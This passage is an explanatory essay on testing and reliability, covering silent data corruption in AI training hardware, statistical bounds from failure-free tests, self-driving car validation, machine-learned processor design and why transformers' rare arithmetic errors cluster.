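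Training a large AI model uses thousands of chips for weeks on one calculation, so even rare defects matter. Google expected silent corruption to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). For a later generation, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the system immediately repeated any training step whose measurements looked suspicious. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption, or about one in every 6,700 training steps. This figure excludes any corruption that left the measurements looking normal.

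The damage can be confined to very few parameters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 graphics processors in which engineers traced one case to 32 consecutive parameters out of two trillion. Their values had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) mentions an error that depended on the type of data and was hard to reproduce.

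*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) measured how much defective machines differ from one another. The team took 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, paired each with a healthy one and trained the same language model on both. After each part of the calculation, they replaced the faulty machine's results with the healthy machine's so that errors could not build up. Three of the 15 made no errors in this experiment. The worst got about 3% of the values wrong in one part of the calculation, and another got about seven in a quadrillion wrong. On some machines, errors came in bursts separated by long stretches of correct work.

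### What a second chip can reveal

Ma and colleagues could attribute every difference to a defect because all their healthy machines gave identical results. Comparing two chips of the same design works for the same reason. If one chip in a thousand corrupts data and the defects are independent, both chips will corrupt data in about one in a million random pairs. Even then, an error would go unnoticed only if both chips made the same mistake on the same input.

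Chips with the same design error usually make the same mistake, so machines that work as designed may all agree on a wrong answer. Two flawed Pentiums would have agreed on every wrong quotient, and Nicely found the bug because he compared a Pentium with a 486.

Two chips with the same design error can behave differently when the error depends on more than the program and its data. Two 386s could disagree because one had slightly more electrical margin. The Intel prefix bug may show up in a comparison of two chips if the interruption comes at a different moment on each. Two AMD servers started on the same day would hang at about the same time, but one started a month later would still be running when the first failed.

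Mitra and colleagues estimate that duplicating a circuit so that everything runs twice adds more than 100% to chip area and energy use. But a defective chip keeps making errors, so occasional checks will eventually expose it, although it may corrupt some data first. Meta describes a scheme that repeats training steps on spare machines at random intervals and halts the training if the results differ.

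Comparing two chips can reveal a design error only if their designs differ, and even then it may miss an error that both designs share. *ReFuzz* (2025) reports a bug shared by three processors, Rocket Core and two versions of BOOM. All three wrongly include two kinds of instruction in their count of completed instructions, because their designers used the same module for the counter. A tester who compared this count on any two of them would have found no difference.

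## What does a random test with no failures prove?

Comparing a processor's results with another source of answers can show that a result is wrong, but most comparisons find no errors. The tester then has to decide what a long run of correct answers proves. We can use statistics to answer this precisely for random testing, in which the tester draws inputs independently from the test distribution and counts the failures.

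### The 3/n bound

Let p be the failure rate under the test distribution. One test comes out right with probability 1 − p, so n tests all come out right with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. By convention, testers rule out every failure rate that would allow a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

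Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. If a thousand tests produce no failures, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. With a million tests, the limit is 3 in a million.

The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate above 3/n would have passed the test less than 5% of the time. The probability that this system's failure rate is below 3/n also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the test, so it may not be 95%.

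Even a good system can easily fail such a test. A system with a failure rate of exactly 3/n completes n tests without an error only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system needs a failure rate about 28 times lower than the 3/n bound.

### When tests find failures

If m of the n tests fail, the failure rate has a lower limit as well as an upper one. The upper limit is the rate at which m or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which m or more would. The probability of m or fewer failures is a binomial sum,

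Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), for i from 0 to m,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i tests fail. The range between the two limits is the Clopper-Pearson interval, named after the statisticians who published it in 1934. It uses no approximation, and it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time. Three failures in a million tests, for example, give a range from 0.6 to 8.8 per million. If there are no failures, only the upper limit is needed, so it can use the whole 5%, which leads back to 3/n.

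Measuring a failure rate takes many more tests than showing that it is low. The number of failures in n tests averages np and typically strays from that average by √(np), or by a fraction 1/√(np) of it. To bring this relative error down to r, a tester needs

n = 1/(p × r²).

For an error of 10%, that means testing until about 100 failures have occurred, however rare they are. (This is the typical error. To be 95% confident of staying within r, the tester needs about four times as many tests.)

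| Accuracy | Failure rate | Clean tests to show it | Time at one test per second | Tests to measure it within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three nines | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes | 100,000 |
| Four nines | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours | 1 million |
| Five nines | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3.5 days | 10 million |
| Six nines | 1 in a million | 3 million | 5 weeks | 100 million |
| Seven nines | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 year | 1 billion |
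| Eight nines | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 10 years | 10 billion |
| Nine nines | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years | 100 billion |

### What the average can hide

The 3/n bound applies to the average over all inputs. After a million clean tests, the overall failure rate is below 3 in a million. But a slice that holds one input in 10,000 received only about 100 of those tests, so its failure rate could be 3%. A slice that holds one input in 10 million probably received no tests at all, and the system could fail on every input in it.

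If a slice makes up a share w of the test inputs and fails at rate s, it contributes w × s to the overall failure rate. That contribution can't exceed 3/n, so s can't exceed 3/(nw). For a slice whose share is below 3/n, this limit is above 100%, so it rules nothing out.

Suppose a circuit's only flaw is that it gets x − x wrong. Two random 32-bit numbers are equal about once in 4.3 billion pairs, so ruling out this flaw with 95% confidence would take about 13 billion random subtractions without an error. A tester who deliberately tried equal inputs, such as 5 − 5, would need only one subtraction to check for it.

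### When use differs from testing

The bound also assumes that inputs in use arrive as often as they did in testing. Let t(x) be the probability of input x in the test distribution and u(x) its probability in the operating distribution. As before, f(x) is 1 if the system gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. If no input is more than k times as frequent in use as in testing, then u(x) is at most k × t(x), and

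failure rate in use = Σ u(x) f(x) ≤ k × Σ t(x) f(x).

The last sum is the failure rate in testing. After n clean tests, the failure rate in use is therefore below 3k/n, and keeping the original bound takes k times as many tests. This worst case occurs only if every failure is on an input that is k times as common in use as in testing, but a tester who doesn't know which inputs fail can't safely assume a lower bound. If an input occurs in use but never in testing, k is infinite and the tests give no bound.

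(A difference between distributions can also help the tester. Importance sampling deliberately draws more inputs where failures are likely and then corrects for having done so.)

For the Pentium, k can be enormous. Pratt's whole numbers up to 100, each reduced by a millionth, form 10,000 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming up in a division. Among random double-precision numbers, the chance of each pair is about 1 in 2^104, leaving exponents aside. The ratio of these probabilities makes k about 2 × 10^27, so no feasible number of random divisions could give a useful bound on the failure rate for this kind of work. The failure rate on Pratt's numbers was about 20 million times the rate on random numbers, a far smaller increase than k would allow.

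### Four hours with a finished Pentium

Random testing could still have found the bug, since one failure was enough. According to Pratt, random operands produced an error once in 9 billion divisions on average, and a Pentium doing about 2 million divisions a second could run that many in 75 minutes. A test of that length would have had a 63% chance of hitting at least one error. Running three times as many divisions would have taken under four hours and raised the chance to 95%. Checking the answers, for example by repeating the divisions on a 486, would have taken additional time. Kaiser's home test of 25 billion reciprocals was on this scale.

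But this requires a finished chip. Before manufacture, engineers have only a description of the circuit, which they run in a simulator. The real chip's transistors all work at once, but the simulator has to calculate what the different parts do largely one after another, so each tick of the clock can take thousands or millions of steps on the computer running it. If, for illustration, a simulator were 100,000 times slower than the chip, 9 billion divisions would take 14 years on one computer and over seven weeks on a hundred.

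Simulating the division method alone would be much quicker. It would have exposed the bug only if the simulated table contained the mistake, and accounts differ on when the mistake arose.

### Ultra-high reliability

Testing the finished product is also too slow for some systems. Some critical aircraft equipment, for example, must fail less than once in a billion hours. In 1993, two papers argued that testing alone cannot demonstrate such reliability.

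Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for 1.1 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one. Budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. If the system handles ten inputs a second, its failure rate per input must be below 2.8 × 10^−15, a reliability of more than fourteen nines.

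Extrapolating from past bug fixes doesn't make testing short enough to be practical. In this method, called a reliability growth model, engineers fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried it on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, fixing the first six bugs had reduced the failure rate to 0.08% per input. If the trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 bugs to meet the target. But each remaining bug is rarer than the last, and finding the twenty-third alone would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug needed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

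Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs slowly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month would reach its expected first failure after 16 days of testing instead of 1.1 million years. They don't expect faster testing to help with flight controls, which need ten or more inputs every second.

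Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, imagine an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for T hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that the program will run for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t), so the chance that it will last another T hours is one half. To have even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the observer must first see a billion hours without one, or about 114,000 years.

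Fixing bugs brings diminishing returns because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Later repairs take longer to make and improve the system less. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and testing would need another long run without failures to show that it didn't.

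*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) stands by Littlewood and Strigini's earlier argument but rejects the fixed numerical limits that others had read into it. Computers had become fast enough to run very long tests on emulators, and the main doubts had shifted to whether the test equipment and its source of correct answers could be trusted. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant was required to fail at most once in 10 million demands, but a proposed reactor design called for at most one failure in a billion. By the 3/n rule, that raises the number of tests needed without a failure from 30 million to 3 billion.

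According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industry standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its strictest safety level, but also notes that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### How far must a self-driving car drive?

The best-known application of the 3/n bound is to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, starts from the American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, which self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no more dangerous than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

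If the cars did cause deaths at that rate, measuring it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving and 96 deaths. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to compare injury rates. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

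Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost that far, but largely by carrying passengers. In September 2026, it announced that its driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles by the end of June. By its count, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse.

This is strong evidence about injuries on the roads where the cars drive, but it isn't the demonstration Kalra and Paddock described. They required 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo doesn't count deaths separately in its announcement. Their benchmark also covers every kind of American road, while Waymo's figures come from five metropolitan areas. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts had raised a similar objection to the company's earlier figures, because the cars drove only on urban roads mapped in advance. The factor k is infinite for a road type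 the cars never used.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Littlewood and Strigini's observer began with no opinion, but real assessors often know something about a system before testing it. They may have checked its design, proved parts of it correct or watched similar systems in use. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results. The assessor states a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, then updates it with the test results to get a posterior distribution.

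When tests find no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior distribution, and few assessors can justify a complete one. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood and others introduced in 2011, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. The calculation then uses whichever prior distribution fits those beliefs and gives the least confidence in the system.

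Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this method to RAND's problem. Their assessor has a confidence θ, before any road testing, that the car already meets an ambitious goal g, a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The claim to be established is the weaker one that the death rate is below b, the human rate. The least favourable prior gives probability θ to a death rate of exactly g and the rest to a rate just above b. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is below b is

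θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

If θ is 90%, this reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If θ is 50%, it takes 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure, and if θ is 10%, it takes 476 million. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no miles.

The saving therefore comes entirely from the assessor's confidence before the test, which needs evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety system that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. This is reasonable, but the Pentium's designers were also confident in their division table, which was wrong. An assessor who relied on their confidence would have asked for less testing.

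The calculation also can't support a claim stricter than the goal g, however far the car drives, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below g.

Evidence from one setting also transfers poorly to another. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to a second. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, more than it needed in the first city, because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to believe that it meets the goal. The same figures apply to a software update that the assessor believes has made the car no worse.

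### Dependent tests and missing details

All these calculations assume that one test's result doesn't affect the chance of failure in the next. A tester can ensure this by drawing random operands for a divider whose answers depend only on the two operands. But road conditions persist, so a car in heavy rain may make several mistakes in a row and then drive for weeks without one.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent. They find that after enough tests without a failure, further clean tests can reduce the assessor's confidence in the system, because a very long clean run may mean that the system has been in easy conditions, in which even an unreliable system would rarely fail. In some cases, a few failures would have given the assessor more confidence than none. They also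 conclude that testing is futile if the assessor starts with too little confidence.

A record that leaves out what kind of failure occurred can also mislead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car's plan. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false alarm) or by missing a danger. If the monitor hasn't failed at all, it makes no difference whether the record distinguishes the two.

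After one failure, the assessor needs far more correct decisions to regain confidence if the record identifies the kind of mistake. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. If the record shows only that a mistake occurred, about 10 billion further correct decisions restore the assessor's confidence. If it also shows which kind occurred, the assessor needs about 10 trillion, even after assuming that each kind has a probability of at least 10^−15, and without that assumption no number of correct decisions is enough.

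This is because the least favourable prior can now include the more specific possibility that a good monitor would sometimes miss a danger but never raise a false alarm. A single false alarm would then prove that the monitor isn't a good one. Few assessors would believe that good monitors behave this way, but the method requires them to allow for it until they have evidence against it. Leaving the detail out of the record hides this possibility from the calculation without providing that evidence, so the calculation can give too much confidence even though it looks cautious.

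When nobody recorded which kind each failure was, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest result. For two failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each.

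## What does 99.99999999999% accuracy mean for a processor learned from examples?

Designers can also aim for a long run of tests without a failure. In December 2021, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent a manufacturer the design for a processor whose logic no engineer had written. A program had generated it in under five hours from examples of inputs and correct outputs. Cheng, Jin and colleagues report in *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) that the finished chip runs Linux and performs about as well as Intel's 80486SX, a processor from 1991. They aimed for an accuracy above 99.99999999999% (thirteen nines), or less than one error in 10 trillion.

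The processor, called Enlightenment-1, has about 4.3 million logic gates. It follows RISC-V, an open standard that specifies what each instruction must do. The team treats the whole processor as one function. The input is 1,798 bits, which hold the current instruction and the register values, so there are about 10^541 possible inputs. The output is 1,826 bits, which include the next register values. The team's conference paper, Cheng, Jin and colleagues' *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples*, reports using fewer than 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) random training examples.

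The correct outputs can come from a simulator or from an existing processor that runs the same instructions. So the method saves engineers from writing the circuit's logic, but it needs something that already behaves correctly.

### Splitting, sampling and merging

The program represents the circuit as a Binary Speculation Diagram, which works like a flowchart of questions about single input bits. Each output bit has its own diagram, and the diagrams can share parts. The program builds them as follows:

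1. Choose one input bit and split the inputs into two branches, one where the bit is 0 and one where it is 1.
2. In each branch, draw n random inputs and look up the correct output for each.
3. If all n outputs are 0, treat the branch as a constant 0. If they are all 1, treat it as a constant 1. Otherwise, split the branch again on another bit.
4. If two branches behave alike on all the sampled inputs, treat them as the same function and build it only once.

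At each split, the program picks the bit that most improves accuracy on the samples. Without the merging in step 4, every split could double the number of branches. The team allowed up to a million samples per branch to decide whether to merge.

Cheng and colleagues demonstrate the method on an adder for two 8-bit numbers. The adder's highest output bit is the carry out of the top column. To compute it, the program splits first on the top bit of one number and then on the top bit of the other. Two 0s always give an output of 0 and two 1s always give 1, so these branches are constants. If the bits differ, the output is 1 only when a carry arrives from the right. This is true whichever bit is the 1, so the program merges the other two branches. Determining whether a carry arrives is the same problem with shorter numbers. The finished diagram for the whole adder has 139 nodes. Without merging,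 and with the bits chosen in random order, it would have about 65,536.

The team proves two theorems about the method. The first is that splitting a branch never lowers accuracy if each new branch takes its more common output, since both halves could keep the old constant and do no worse. The Institute of Computing Technology's *Breakthroughs in the State Key Laboratory of Processors* describes this as a proof that accuracy rises "gradually up to 100%". But guaranteeing 100% this way could take as many as 2^1,798 branches. In practice the program stops much earlier, and the samples determine where.

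The second theorem limits the damage from merging two branches that are not quite the same. Suppose they differ on a share r of their inputs. The chance that K samples miss every difference is (1 − r)^K, so the expected error is r × (1 − r)^K, which is always less than 1/K. From this the team derives that, after T merging stages, the probability of an error larger than δ is at most

T/(K × δ).

This bound shrinks towards zero as K grows, but with a million samples and the target error of 10^−13, it is 10 million times T. Since no probability exceeds 1, the theorem guarantees nothing at that accuracy. To bring the bound down to 5% for even a single merge, the program would need 200 trillion samples. The bound is pessimistic, because a mistake in a small branch affects only a small part of the input space. The real circuit may therefore be far more accurate than the bound suggests, but the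 evidence for that has to come from tests.

### Where the thirteen nines come from

Cheng and colleagues infer their accuracy target from Intel's validation of the Pentium 4. They write that Intel ran one billion tests of 10,000 instructions each, or 10^13 instructions, and conclude that a processor's accuracy should be above thirteen nines. By the 3/n bound, that many instructions without an error would support a slightly weaker claim, that the error rate is below three in 10 trillion. That claim would also apply only to instructions drawn the same way as those in the tests.

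The article they cite for the billion tests doesn't contain that figure. Bentley, in *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor*, reports that Intel simulated 238 billion clock cycles before sending the design for manufacture. This took several thousand computers, but a finished chip running at 1 GHz would complete that many cycles in about four minutes. Ten trillion instructions would be a more plausible total for tests on finished chips. Intel (2001) describes such tests, in which engineers ran long random sequences of instructions on the Pentium 4 and compared the resulting memory contents with a simulator's.

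Bentley's account gives good reasons not to judge a processor by how many tests it has passed. Intel's main suite of over 12,000 tests exercised less than 10% of the possible paths through the processor's microcode. The test writers had arranged memory to avoid slow events such as page faults, which occur when a program needs data that is not currently in memory. When they changed the tests to cause these events, they found several more bugs.

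A bug in the Pentium 4's multiplier was even harder to trigger. It affected only certain operands, and only when the processor was rounding up. Bentley calculates that random operands would meet the condition about once in 5 × 10^20 attempts. A multiplier with this bug is accurate to twenty nines on random numbers, far beyond Cheng and colleagues' target. Testing it with 10^13 random multiplications would have had about one chance in 50 million of exposing the bug. Intel's engineers found it before manufacture by trying to prove mathematically that the circuit met its specification. Bentley thought it could easily have escaped all other testing and led to a recall like the original Pentium's.

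The target also depends on what counts as a typical input. Cheng and colleagues define success as giving the right output on a fraction 1 − ε of all possible inputs, with ε close to zero. This average-case standard gives every pattern of 1,798 bits the same weight, although hardly any of these patterns would occur in a real program. The conference paper instead requires the output for each input to be correct with probability at least 1 − ε. A finished circuit is either always right or always wrong on a given input, so that probability could only refer to chance in the learning process. This guarantee would be much stronger because it would cover rare inputs as well as common ones, but neither theorem establishes it.

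Even if errors were spread evenly over the instructions that programs use, thirteen nines of accuracy would not be especially high for a processor. At one instruction per cycle, a 300 MHz chip like this one executes 10^13 instructions in about nine hours. A chip that only just met the target would average one error in that time, and a thousand such chips would together average one about every 33 seconds.

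### How sampling can erase an equality test

A hypothetical defect, which no one has found in the chip, shows how the sampling rule can go wrong.

Suppose the program has to learn a circuit that outputs 1 if two 32-bit numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. If it samples a million random pairs, there is a 99.98% chance that none are equal. Every sampled output is then 0, so the program treats the circuit as a constant 0 and stops splitting.

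The resulting circuit is 99.99999998% accurate on random pairs, but it is wrong every time the numbers are equal, as they often are in real programs. For example, a loop that should end when a counter reaches its limit would never end.

This circuit falls short of thirteen nines, so a long enough random test would catch the flaw. The same flaw is harder to detect in a whole processor, where most random inputs don't test for equality. RISC-V has an instruction that jumps to another part of the program if two registers are equal. Ten fixed bits identify it, so it makes up about one in 1,024 random instruction words. If a processor with 32-bit registers always treated two different registers as unequal, this instruction would fail on about one random input in 4.4 trillion. The processor would be 99.99999999998% accurate, just below the target. With 64-bit registers, its error rate would be more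 than a billion times lower than the target allows.

Cheng and colleagues address this kind of problem in several ways. They take some of their examples from existing programs and test cases, where equal numbers are common. They also test each version of the circuit, and when it fails a test, their program takes more examples from the test cases and continues splitting. As an example of when to stop, they suggest the point at which the circuit has passed one billion tests.

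These measures would very probably fix the equality test, but possibly only in part. Suppose a test fails on the pair 5 and 5. The diagram must now output 1 for this pair, so the program splits the branch that contains it. If it splits on the leading bits first, it will eventually reach a branch where the first 12 bits of both numbers are 0. In that branch, random choices for the remaining 20 bits produce an equal pair about once in a million, often enough for the program to start finding the general rule from its samples. It could then learn to recognise equal pairs for all numbers below about a million. It might still get larger numbers wrong until another test failed or it merged their branches with the corrected one.

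The finished chip provides better evidence than the accuracy figure. It ran Linux and SPEC CINT2000, a standard collection of demanding programs, and a processor that could not recognise equal numbers would be very unlikely to run either. This shows that the operations these programs rely on mostly work, but it is much weaker evidence about operations they rarely or never perform, since the original Pentium also ran ordinary software well despite its division bug.

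Cheng and colleagues add that their method is compatible with formal tools, which can check a circuit for all inputs at once. The diagram is explicit logic, so engineers can examine any part of it with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any input satisfies a given logical condition. This is an advantage over a neural network. But as Cheng and colleagues point out, formal methods need a formal specification to compare the circuit with, and their program learns from examples so that it doesn't need one. Engineers who wanted a proof, for instance by formal equivalence checking, would have to get a specification from elsewhere.

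### The 2025 successor

Enlightenment-1 completes each instruction before it starts the next. In *QiMeng-CPU-v2*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a successor that can run several instructions at once. It has about 17 million gates, and they report that it is about 380 times as fast as Enlightenment-1 and comparable to the ARM Cortex-A53, a processor from the 2010s.

An instruction often needs a result that an earlier one hasn't finished computing. The new processor contains a learned predictor that supplies the missing value in advance. The predictor can also give no prediction, in which case the instruction waits. A wrong prediction would make the processor compute a wrong result, but an unnecessary wait would only slow it down a little. The team therefore trains the predictor to give no prediction whenever the value is uncertain.

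Their method then checks the predictor with an SMT solver, a relative of the SAT solver that can also reason about numbers. If the predictor fails, the program trains it on more examples until it passes. The check can cover inputs that no sample contained, so it is stronger evidence than any number of tests. But it covers only the predictor, and the team builds the rest of the processor from a simpler one, such as a design produced by the earlier method. Any error in that design could remain.

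The processor as a whole, running on reprogrammable hardware, correctly executed more than 10^12 instructions from real programs, including Linux and the SPEC benchmarks. If these had been independent random tests, they would put the error rate below three in a trillion, a limit still 30 times the target. They provide less evidence than that because programs spend much of their time repeating the same few instructions on similar data. However, instructions from real programs reveal more about ordinary use than random bit patterns do. The chip itself was still awaiting manufacture when the paper appeared.

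### Verify and repair

Both processors belong to QiMeng, a project that aims to automate the design of processors and their basic software. *QiMeng* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to have a specialised language model write the circuit descriptions. The team sees guaranteeing correctness as a central obstacle, because language models generate output probabilistically. One of their models, CodeV-R1, got 72.9% of the circuits in one benchmark right at the first attempt. Neither processor was designed with the planned language model, and in mid-2025 the team had not yet combined the project's parts into a complete system.

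Zhang and colleagues propose repeated verification and repair to get from 72.9% to a working processor. The system converts the model's circuit into a Binary Speculation Diagram, samples some inputs, and compares the circuit's outputs with the correct ones. Where they differ, it splits the faulty node further and tests again. Each repair increases the diagram's accuracy, which the team says "asymptotically approaches 100%" as the cycle repeats.

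With this loop, engineers would no longer have to diagnose each error themselves, and a circuit that starts out mostly wrong can become almost entirely right. But the loop repairs only errors that appear in the samples. If it tested the constant-0 equality circuit on a million random pairs, it would almost certainly find no errors.

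## Why do the rare errors of neural networks cluster?

A program that learns a circuit from random samples can miss the case where two numbers are equal, because equal numbers almost never turn up in the samples. Neural networks also learn from samples, and their rare errors often have something in common. To find out what, researchers need tasks where a computer can check every answer. They have mostly used arithmetic and games with known perfect play.

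An early example was the Neural GPU, a network that Kaiser and Sutskever designed for learning algorithms from examples. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained it to multiply decimal numbers, and it handled random numbers of up to 100 digits almost perfectly. It got 2 × 2 right but could fail when each 2 had many leading zeros. It also had trouble with additions that required carrying across many digits. Both kinds of input are very rare among random numbers. For example, a random string of 100 digits starts with 99 zeros about once in 10^99 attempts.

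### Carries that cross several nines

More recent experiments mostly use transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer normally writes its answer from left to right, so when it adds two numbers it has to give the leading digit first. That digit can depend on the last column. For example, 555 + 444 is 999, but 555 + 445 is 1000.

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit additions, then worked out how it adds. To calculate each middle digit of the answer, the network uses three columns. It adds the two digits in that digit's own column, checks whether the column to the right produces a carry or sums to exactly 9, in which case it would pass on any carry it received, and checks whether the next column to the right produces a carry.

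This is enough for 45 + 55, where the carry crosses one column that sums to 9. In 445 + 555 the carry crosses two such columns, so it starts too far to the right for the network to take it into account, and the network is unreliable on sums like this.

In a random decimal addition, a column produces a carry of its own with probability 0.45 and sums to 9 with probability 0.1. A carry therefore starts in a particular column and crosses the next two with probability 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0045. In a five-digit addition it can start in any of three columns, and these cases can't overlap, so the method should fail on about 1.35% of random additions. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained another single-layer network of this kind and found that it got 1.26% of a million questions wrong. If the questions were random, long carries could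 account for nearly all of its errors.

The evidence for similar claims about carries is sometimes weaker. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that when transformers add 20-digit numbers, longer than those they trained on, almost all failures involve at least three carries, with at least two in a row. But about 98% of random 20-digit additions meet both conditions, so if the test sums were random, most correct answers would too. The pattern of wrong digits is more informative. Wrong answers usually had only a few, mostly in the first two places, since a transformer has to write those digits before it has worked through the rest of the sum.

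### More examples or a larger network?

A network's errors may cluster this way because it trained on too few examples of that kind of input, but that doesn't explain the errors on long carries. If 1.35% of Quirke and Barez's training sums contained a long carry, the network trained on about 24,000 such sums.

Quirke and colleagues tried several remedies on single-layer networks. More training examples with long carries sped up learning but didn't reduce the final error. Additional attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another, didn't reduce it either. Adding a word between the question and the answer, which gave the network more steps to calculate in, also didn't help. Adding a second layer, with three attention heads in each layer, worked. These results fit Quirke and Barez's earlier suggestion that their network was too small to handle both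 ordinary and long carries, and so learned the more common kind.

The two-layer networks use a method that can handle a carry of any length. They label each column 1 if it certainly produces a carry, 0 if it certainly doesn't, and U (uncertain) if it sums to 9. They then replace each U with the label of the next column to the right, continuing until they reach a 0 or a 1. The rightmost column is never U, because nothing can carry into it.

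Quirke and colleagues also changed 60% of the training data to include more of the difficult cases. Of the 46 networks they studied, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions, and several made none.

But a random test of a million questions can't check the longest carries. In a 13-digit addition, a carry starts in the last column and crosses all the others about once in 2.2 trillion random sums. Better evidence comes from the networks' internal workings. In all 27 accurate networks that could add, Quirke and colleagues found components that carry out the required steps. In one five-digit network, they kept 48 of the 152 components and replaced each of the other components' outputs with its average. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 components chosen at random. This is good evidence about the method the network uses, but it doesn't prove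 that it applies the method correctly to every sum.

Another cluster does seem to come from a shortage of examples. When an early network subtracted a number from itself, it output −000000 instead of +000000. Two random six-digit numbers are equal about once in a million, and a training run used only one to four million examples, so this case would have come up a handful of times at most. Quirke and colleagues raised the share of such pairs in the training data to 0.6%. One of their later six-digit networks made no errors in a million subtractions, but a random test of that size contains only about one pair of equal numbers.

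### A network whose failures came in stages

A network can also be trained on every step of a calculation and still fail to combine the steps. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a very small transformer on all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100. (OOD, or "out of distribution", refers to inputs unlike those in training.) Adding one column requires two digits and a possible carry from the right, and the training data contained all 200 combinations of these. Anyone who had learned the rule for one column could add numbers of any length.

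The network got 92% of the sums right in the format it had trained on, such as 49+07=056. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero, as in 049+007=0056, it got 0.08% right. Training on both formats raised this to 44% but lowered accuracy on the original format to 59%.

The network still got nearly all genuine three-digit sums wrong. In the training sums, the hundreds digit of the answer was always 0 or 1, depending on whether there was a carry. The network had apparently learned to treat that position as a carry marker rather than a digit. Shintani added examples that contradicted this. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the network then got the top two digits right 69% of the time, but the whole answer only 3% of the time. Adding the same number of ordinary examples had almost no effect.

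Next, Shintani added examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones. Accuracy on the three groups of three-digit sums rose to between 54% and 70%, compared with 31% to 42% for a control group. In a larger version of the network, almost all remaining errors in answers with the right top two digits were in the tens digit. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. Another set of targeted examples raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%.

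This network was never close to perfect, so we can't use it to estimate how common such clusters are in nearly perfect systems. But it does show why the usual way of testing a network may miss them. Researchers often set aside a random fifth of their data for testing. Shintani found that a simple table of the column steps in the other four-fifths would give the correct answer to every two-digit sum set aside. When he set aside the sums with sustained carries instead, the table gave the correct answer to none of them.

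### Long sums in commercial language models

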